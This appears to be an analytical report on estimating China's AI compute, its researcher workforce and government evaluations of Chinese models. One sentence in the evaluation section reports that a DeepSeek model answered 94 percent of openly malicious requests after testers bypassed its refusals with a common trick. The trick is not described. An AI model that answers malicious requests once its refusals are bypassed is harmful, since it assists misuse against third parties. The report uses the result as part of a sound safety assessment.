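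The conversion rate between Huawei and Nvidia chips also depends on whether they are used for training or inference. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one of Nvidia's current GB300 chips does the inference work of three to five Huawei chips, but the training work of eight to ten. A single total therefore can't describe China's capacity for both training and inference.

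### What analysts can see and what they guess

ChinaTalk's total has four parts, which the table gives in H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Central value | 90% range | Observed | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales in the filings of Nvidia and AMD | How many of the early A100s, sold worldwide, went to China |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports on shipments | Huawei's exact output and real performance |
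| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments and press investigations | How much smuggling nobody detects |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | A few known data centres and tender documents | Nearly everything else |

The two best-documented sources make up slightly less than half of the total. Stockpiled processors and memory parts don't have their own row because they become compute only when someone builds them into chips, so listing them separately would count them twice. But they matter a great deal for forecasts of next year's output.

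Rented capacity is the largest part of China's computing power and the hardest to estimate. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. He doubted that Chinese labs could use distant data centres for large training runs, but a reader objected that distance should not prevent it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which supports the reader. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. The high end is roughly all the compute available for anyone to rent, so it is an upper limit and would be a very poor estimate of what China rents.

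Satellite images help to count some of China's domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses images of cooling equipment at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia to estimate the site's power supply, and from that how many chips it could run. It puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the largest American data centre. The images don't show the chips themselves, so Epoch also has to judge which ones Huawei installed.

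Two checks gave figures close to the total. Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work, and ChinaTalk reports that he also arrived at about 2.8 million. Corvino admitted to more guesswork, and two estimates this uncertain could easily have differed by a million, so the close match is partly luck. A reader also pointed to a speech by a Chinese official who put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official was using the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

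Published shares of world compute vary even more, mostly because analysts include different things. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 percent of the AI compute shipped since 2022 had ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is about 14 percent. An official who saw the three figures in that order might mistake the differences in method for a near tripling of China's share.

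### Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about four times as many, 805,000 for 2025 after 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000.

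Much of this gap may arise because the lower figure leaves out chips assembled from foreign-made silicon. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) describes the 200,000 as the number Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC despite American export controls. Each 910C needs two dies, so the stock was enough for up to 1.4 million chips. If the 200,000 covers only chips with Chinese-made dies, it could be roughly right even if the total was 800,000. But Kessler spoke of "production capacity", which most listeners would have taken to mean everything Huawei could deliver.

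To estimate domestic production, analysts multiply the number of silicon wafers by the dies that fit on each wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work, then divide by the number of dies in each chip. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a standard wafer. Epoch's report gives the example of a phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect density, about 18 percent of the 910C's much larger dies would work. This gives 20,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.18, or about 3.5 million working dies a year, enough for more than 1.7 million chips at two dies each.

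But each chip also needs memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory dies, and Chinese companies have only begun to produce it in volume. Epoch estimates that in 2026 they can supply enough for about 240,000 Huawei chips. An analyst who counts only wafers would therefore overestimate the number of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory about sevenfold. Many wafers started in one year also become chips in the next, because SMIC takes around eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

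For 2026 Epoch's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips, made up as follows:

- 750,000 chips with slower Chinese memory
- 430,000 older 910Cs, which use stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory
- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 chips with newly smuggled memory

Together these come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent. The smuggled memory is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and says it should be treated as a scenario. About 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on that memory.

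Estimates in different units can look further apart than they are. In testimony to the Senate in June, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, each several times as powerful as an H100. The institute also put Huawei's output at 1 or 2 percent of all American production, while Epoch compared it with Nvidia's alone. The institute's estimate is probably still lower than Epoch's, but by much less than the difference between the raw numbers.

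Counting chips that are planned or licensed but not yet delivered also inflates estimates of China's computing power. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have them soon. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" of Nvidia's H200 to China relative to the licences granted, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls.

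Epoch also shows how to present a worst case. It estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that type of memory in 2028, worth more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch calls this scenario implausible and keeps it separate from its median estimate.

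### Smuggled chips

The first widely used estimate of smuggling came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The evidence included press reports of single orders as large as 2,400 H100s, as well as 132 listings for banned chips on Chinese marketplaces. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied about 100,000 H100s in all, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. If the median was right, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, but CNAS's range was 1 to 40 percent.

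Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure blends two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts from cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, starts from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. Their agreement gives the total some support, but they are not fully independent because some cases appear in both.

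The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the second, press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported.

It is tempting to treat such cases as a minimum, on the grounds that police never catch everyone. But Epoch calls the total "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some diverted chips may never have reached China. How firm the minimum is depends on the standard of proof:

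| Standard of proof | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| A plea deal in one case, Hao Global | 1,776 |
| Supermicro servers that the indictment explicitly says reached China | About 29,000 |
| All alleged cases | About 282,000 |
| Epoch's median, allowing for undetected cases | 660,000 |

The second figure assumes that those servers, worth $510 million, had the same mix of chips as the whole case. Epoch is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about smugglers that prosecutors have not shown to be true.

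Above that level, the estimate depends mostly on what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch's central guess is 25 percent, partly borrowed from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If all the allegations were accurate, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a true total of about 350,000, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million. No one has evidence from chip smuggling itself that would settle the rate.

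New evidence has changed these estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment, so an analyst reporting the earlier figure should have had low confidence in it.

Trade records offer a partly independent check on estimates of chip smuggling. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Not every server holds AI chips, but the gap is consistent with hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents being smuggled through Malaysia alone.

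*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article published on 4 December, makes the newest claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and network, so this would be about 1.1 million H100s. It could be nearer 2 million H100-equivalents if most were newer chips, which do more work per kilowatt. Either figure is well above Epoch's median, although the total may include chips that arrived in 2026.

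### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and its 50,000

The best-known dispute about Chinese compute concerned DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company published a technical report on its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. When the company's next model became famous in January 2025, many people repeated the $5.6 million as the cost of building that model, or of building DeepSeek itself. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s.

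These numbers are consistent. DeepSeek used the 2,048 chips for one training run of about eight weeks, and the $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent them for that time. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The 50,000 is an estimate of all the chips the company could use. Cunningham estimates that the final run takes a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. On that basis, V3 needed at least 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million in rent, excluding salaries, data and failed projects.

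SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips in January 2025, but as a mix of roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the much weaker H20s. That comes to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, half of what Wang's wording implied. Even so, the V3 run would have used little more than 1 percent of such a fleet's annual capacity.

Officials could misread either number. If they took the $5.6 million as the full cost of a frontier lab, they would expect dozens of new rivals and might conclude that export controls were pointless. If they assumed that training V3 took 50,000 chips, they would underestimate what a lab with only a few thousand can do.

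A similar confusion is possible now. In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation. Cunningham finds that ratio fair for inference, but for training the Huawei chips would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some part of V4's training, but the evidence does not show that it used them for pre-training, the most demanding stage. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

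### Every figure at its high end

ChinaTalk's estimate shows how an honest analyst can stack worst cases when adding up a total. The high ends of its four ranges (570,000, 1.345 million, 1.1 million and 1.8 million) sum to 4.8 million, the published high end of the total. The four low ends sum to about 1.75 million, close to the published low end.

The total would reach 4.8 million only if imports, domestic production, smuggling and renting were all near their highest plausible values. If the errors in the four estimates are independent and roughly lognormal, the 90 percent range for the total is about 2.3 to 4 million, and the chance of more than 4.8 million is around 1 in 100. A reader of the published range would take that chance to be 1 in 20. The errors may not be independent, however. Weak enforcement could increase both smuggling and renting, which would widen the range. But companies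 that can easily rent chips have less need to smuggle them, which would narrow it.

Adding high values together gave 1.7 times the median, but multiplying them inflates an estimate much more. CNAS and Epoch estimate the 2024 smuggling market partly by multiplying the number of dealers, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. Multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million chips. That is more than ten times either of the published medians, 136,000 and 169,000, and more than twice the top of CNAS's own range. Both groups avoided this by simulating the whole ranges.

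### Who gains from a high or low number

A high estimate of Huawei's output helps companies that want to sell American chips to China, because they can argue that a ban only loses Nvidia customers if China will soon make plenty of its own. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Bloomberg reported that officials had taken into account estimates that production of Huawei's 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, disputed those estimates in a letter to the commerce secretary. Epoch later estimated 2026 production of the 910C at 430,000, so he seems to have been right. He also objected to a comparison in which a Huawei system matched Nvidia's best, because the Huawei system used more than five times as many chips.

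Low estimates help people who want to keep export controls, including Moolenaar, because a large Chinese shortage suggests that the controls work. Kessler, who heads the bureau that enforces them, has a similar interest, but he also warned Congress against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), and said that China was catching up quickly. Huawei's interest is less clear. High estimates of its chips could attract customers, but in June 2025 Chinese state media quoted its chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated the company's achievements.

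The same estimate of chip smuggling can support opposite policies. CNAS used its estimate to argue for a larger enforcement budget, $313 million instead of $191 million. An opponent of export controls could cite the same estimate as proof that the controls have failed. Nvidia would presumably prefer a low estimate, since a high one could lead to stricter rules on its sales.

These interests would matter more if the estimates fed directly into the rules. In August 2025 the House committee proposed using an annual intelligence assessment of what China can make to set the limit on chip exports. Under such a rule, a higher estimate would allow more American sales, so chip companies would have a strong reason to give analysts evidence that raised it. The proposal asked for an assessment with medium or high confidence, which the evidence on Huawei might support but the evidence on smuggled and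 rented chips would not.

### Why compute limits capability only loosely

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how good China's models are, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. One of the most important is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, or piece of text. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. LongCat was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 10²⁵, operations. If all of its parameters had been active, the figure would have been 33 times higher.

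Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meituan's LongCat show how far compute and capability can diverge. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained K3 on. If it used about as much as Meituan did, Cunningham estimates that K3 needed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 American executive order required companies to report training runs. LongCat took nearly half as much compute as K3 but performs much worse, at about the level of smaller American models. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, further weakens the link between compute and capability.

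A lab with fewer chips can also train for longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could finish a run on K3's scale in about 49 days, and 27,000 could do it in 90. A 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so the larger cluster equals about 25,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of ChinaTalk's total for the whole country. Keeping that many chips working together is the hard part. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan has since reported training LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without a serious failure.

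A shortage of compute probably won't stop China from training one strong model, but it limits how many labs can do so, how many experiments they can run first, and how many people can use the result. Analysts can estimate the limit on use fairly directly. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, compared with current demand of 3 to 10 trillion from its business customers. American labs also benefit from efficiency gains and can apply them to far more chips, so a Chinese lab that needs less compute than expected may still be behind.

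Analysts who judge China's models by its chip supply can underestimate them, as did the security executive who said in June 2026 that China lacked the chips for a competitive model. The opposite mistake is to conclude that Moonshot must be hiding a large cluster because K3 is too good for the compute the company is known to have. K3's quality alone is weak evidence of a secret stock, because the model may have needed only around 25,000 H100-equivalents for seven weeks, or a few times that for the whole project.

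## Estimating China's AI researchers

DeepSeek and Moonshot have built strong models with relatively few chips, in large part because of their researchers, so analysts also try to estimate how many good researchers China has. Researchers are easier to count than chips because they sign their papers, but it is much harder to infer how good a country's models are from a headcount than from a chip count.

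### Three ways to count

The most quoted figures come from counts of who publishes at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022. Analysts use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin, and the researcher's current employer as the workplace. This misses people who don't publish. Someone training an unreleased model at Anthropic or Moonshot may sign no papers for years. Google was the top institution in the NeurIPS count in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. Google may have lost researchers, or its staff may be publishing less, and analysts can't tell which from the count.

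The author list on a lab's own model paper shows who worked on that system, including engineers who rarely publish at conferences and people who are not researchers. Of the 197 people listed on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance (Zegart and Johnston, 2025, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*).

Hiring and migration records show who moved, but the public ones mostly cover famous people. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (July 2026) listed people from across the sciences, including a Nobel laureate and the creator of a plant identification app. Such a list can't show whether returns are rising, because it doesn't count those who stayed or moved the other way.

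None of these counts includes pay or how many chips each researcher can use. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, counting rented chips, while about 41 percent of the NeurIPS researchers in the latest study work there. On those figures, a researcher in China has about a quarter as much compute as one elsewhere. This comparison is rough because much of the compute is used to serve users, not for research.

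### The NeurIPS counts since 2019

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, published the first Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020, using a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. It repeated the exercise for 2022 in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and closed in 2025. Damien Ma, who had led MacroPolo, then produced a new edition with Binyi Yang in September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

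| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China's share of the workforce grew because more authors had studied in China and a larger share of them stayed. The two changes contributed about equally. If only 37 percent had stayed in 2025, as in 2019, authors who had studied in China and stayed would have made up about 21 percent of all authors instead of 39 percent.

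The American share fell between 2022 and 2025, but the conference more than doubled in size. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the group working in the United States grew by about 60 percent and the group in China more than tripled.

China's lead in 2025 is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Ma and Yang traced just over 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, using career histories that researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission site, as Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. China led by 6.4 points among the authors they traced, but America would still be ahead overall if it led by a little more than four points among the 60 percent they did not trace. The 2022 baseline has also changed. The 2026 edition puts the American share that year at 46 percent, but a Carnegie article from 2025 put it at 42,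 so the share has fallen by either 12 points or 8 since 2022.

### Opposite headlines from one dataset

Journalists drew contrary conclusions from Ma and Yang's numbers within two weeks. The Information published *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, while The Straits Times published *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. Both headlines are accurate. Most of the researchers in China studied there, and few foreigners join them.

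The second reading relies on a ratio of 30 to 1. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described it as 30 Chinese researchers in America for every one who made the reverse move. But in the 2022 edition, the ratio compared researchers of Chinese origin working in America with researchers of American origin working in China. If the 2025 ratio works the same way, it doesn't count a Chinese researcher who earns a doctorate at Stanford and then joins DeepSeek as a reverse move, so it can't show how many Chinese researchers are going home.

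Ma and Yang's "net loss" of 1,729 researchers for China in 2025 is also easy to misread as one year's emigration. The figure is close to the number of traced authors with Chinese first degrees minus the number working in China, so it seems to reflect departures over whole careers. China could have a large net loss by this measure even in a year when more researchers returned than left.

Counts of Chinese AI graduates have been read for years as evidence of both strength and weakness. In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* used such a count and identified brain drain as the problem. That was a fair reading at the time, since 56 percent of the Chinese graduates in the sample were studying or working in America. A large number of graduates strengthens China if they stay, but if most leave, other countries can hire them, so the share who stay is more informative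 than the number who graduate.

### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston, at the Hoover Institution and Stanford, looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, had institutional histories for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for a single year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train first-rate AI researchers without American help, and that export controls alone can't address this.

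The main finding, that 55 percent of DeepSeek's authors had never left Chinese institutions, is probably right, though the figure may be too low. OpenAlex can confuse people who share a name, and the American institutions in the study include Pfizer, a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company. One core author appears to have spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles and Optica, a society for optics research. Some of these careers probably belong to other people, in which case the true share is higher than 55 percent.

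Such errors also weaken the study's claim that the authors with American experience were the most accomplished. If OpenAlex merges two people, the combined record has more employers and more citations, so authors wrongly credited with American experience will also tend to look more accomplished.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5 percent) had only been at Chinese institutions. Because the other 85 affiliations are unknown, the true share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent. The upper part of that range is more likely, because authors with no recorded institution in the first study had published very little and were probably junior. The 31 people on all seven papers were more international, and only ten had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

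### Who went home

Johnston and Zegart also reported that 70 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and treated this as an American failure to keep people. But they studied only people who worked on a Chinese company's models. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America and 100 go home. Any of them working at a lab in China would be among those 100, so someone who studied only that lab would conclude that they all return, although 90 percent stayed in America.

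A better method is to follow researchers in America over time. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, did this with the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who moved to China could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent. The result also covers only people who were already in America by 2019, and Sheehan and Zhuang saw signs that fewer researchers were now coming from China.

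A few returns can matter a great deal, even though each counts for little in a headcount. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who made up one percent of the sample. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, he went home to found Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.

American labs still employ many Chinese researchers. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reported that, according to a leaked list, half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. It also cited an *Economist* analysis that found 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. These shares differ so much that one lab's staff is a poor guide to the staff of other labs.

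The evidence on researchers' movement in 2026 is mostly anecdotal. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China, but the Chinese and American governments have also taken steps to make movement harder. China began requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 28 September that the rule now covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. The rule is not a general ban, and it is unclear how many people it affects. Chinese officials had become more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later ordered Meta to undo (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни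 фахівцям*, 2026, summarising the Bloomberg report). The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

These measures will make the next count harder to interpret. The 69 percent of Chinese graduates who worked in China in 2025 chose to do so before the new travel limits. If the figure reaches 75 percent in 2028, Chinese labs may have become more attractive, or their staff may have found it harder to leave. The limits suggest that Beijing thinks its researchers know something worth protecting, but also that it fears some of them would leave.

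### Papers and patents

Raw totals make China look much further ahead than the NeurIPS counts do. Fortune (2026), reporting on Stanford's annual AI Index, wrote that China led the world in numbers of AI publications and patents. The table's first two rows, which are for 2024, come from the newsletter International Intrigue. The third is a count by the data company Digital Science, reported by 凤凰网.

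| Measure | China | United States | China as a multiple of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patent filings | 35,423 | About a tenth as many | About 10 |
| AI papers | 23,695 | 6,378 | 3.7 |
| Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by workplace | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |

China's lead shrinks as the measure becomes more selective. In 2022 MacroPolo also looked at roughly the top 2 percent of researchers, and the United States was far ahead in that group. An official could therefore truthfully report either that China has ten times as much AI innovation as America or that America has most of the best people, depending on the measure.

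Patents are the least reliable comparison. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reports that fewer than 10 percent of Chinese applications are also filed abroad, so most have to satisfy only Chinese examiners. If that share applies to the filings in the table, fewer than about 3,500 were filed abroad, roughly the total number of American filings. The tenfold lead would then mostly disappear, although a fair comparison would also need the share of American applications filed abroad. The newsletter adds that American papers and patents are cited much more often than Chinese ones.

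### What a headcount can support

Talent counts can't show how many months China's best models trail American ones. China already leads in NeurIPS authors, yet its best models are still behind. The shares in the NeurIPS data change by a few percentage points a year, while a single model release can change the lag by months. China's share of researchers would also look much the same whether its best lab were two months behind or ten, so it is weak evidence for either.

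DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3. About 4,200 of the traced NeurIPS authors work in China, enough to staff nearly thirty teams of that size. Not all of them could train a large model, but a shortage of researchers is unlikely to explain why China has few strong labs. A shortage of chips is a more likely cause.

Talent counts also help analysts forecast several years ahead, because researchers take years to train. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* reported in 2024 that China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018. The first students to enter them could finish doctorates around 2027. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that China's supply of researchers will keep growing for the rest of the decade, whatever either government does about visas.

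Three indicators would be worth tracking between these slow counts:

- **The rate of return.** About 1,500 of the traced NeurIPS 2025 authors studied in China and work in America, judging from the 38 percent share of American-based researchers reported for 2022 in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* and the four-point rise since. At the pace Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 25 of them would move to China in a year. If 50 or more did, analysts should raise their estimate of what Chinese labs will be able to do in two or three years.
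- **Where core staff last worked.** DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to its R1 model. If three or four people in a similar group had recently left an American frontier lab, they would probably bring unpublished training methods, and the lag could shorten within months. Departures from Chinese labs would count the other way. The number of people on every DeepSeek paper was 31 after five papers and still 31 after seven, so the core seems to have held together, although papers can credit staff who have since left.
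- **Researchers who stop publishing.** If several leading authors at one lab disappear from conferences while still employed there, the lab may be working on something it wants to hide. New secrecy rules or a move into product work would look the same, so this should raise the probability of a hidden model only modestly, as in the earlier example of a lab that stops releasing models.

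## Testing Chinese models: the American and British evaluations of 2025 and 2026

Governments can estimate Chinese labs' resources from their chips and researchers. They can also test the labs' models directly, which is easiest when a lab publishes the weights. CAISI, the American testing centre, has tested Chinese models since September 2025. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first study of how far Chinese models lag behind.

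### The first two evaluations

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published CAISI's first results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. The best American model solved "over 20% more" software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but the gap in hacking was larger than that phrase suggests. On two hacking benchmarks, DeepSeek's best model solved 37 and 40 percent of tasks, while the best American models solved 67 and 74 percent, according to scores that CAISI published that December.

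The announcement also covered price, security and political bias. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. The commerce secretary treated all these results together as evidence that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", but a model that is easy to misuse isn't necessarily less capable.

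CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. The gap between K2 Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-5 varied widely between tests. K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent on a multiple-choice exam, against 89.8 for GPT-5, and was slightly ahead on a mathematics contest, 93.1 to 91.8. On one of the hacking benchmarks it scored 40 percent and GPT-5 73.5. By choosing among these scores, a writer could have argued either that China had caught up or that it was far behind.

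### How scores become months

For its 2026 evaluations, CAISI adopted item response theory, a method designed for exams taken by people. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, whereas a plain average gives a student who solves ten hard questions the same mark as one who solves ten easy ones. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

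In the version that CAISI (2026) used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. Because all models share one scale, CAISI can compare models tested on different benchmarks, which is necessary when old models were tested only on old ones.

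CAISI reports ability in points, as chess federations do. A 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so V4 Pro's odds are lower by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 14, a success rate of about 7 percent. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 95 percent of the time, V4 Pro succeeds about 57 percent of the time. Each score has an error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the factor is probably between 11 and 18.

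None of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table shows a fourteenfold gap. The widest gap is on hacking challenges, where V4 Pro solved 32 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent, which makes V4 Pro's odds about five times lower. A benchmark includes some tasks that both models solve easily and some that neither can do, and these pull the two averages together. The factor of 14 therefore comes from the statistical model and depends on its assumptions. One is that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Epoch AI's index does not make this assumption. As scaling01 explains, it estimates a slope for each benchmark, which gives less influence to benchmarks on which strong models barely beat weak ones.

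To convert scores into a lag in months, CAISI plots them against release dates and fits a line through each country's frontier models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier, so its lag was about eight months. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and scored 999, about 200 points higher, a gain of roughly 33 points a month. The choice of tests can change the lag by much more than a 28-point error in the score, which at that pace changes it by less than a month.

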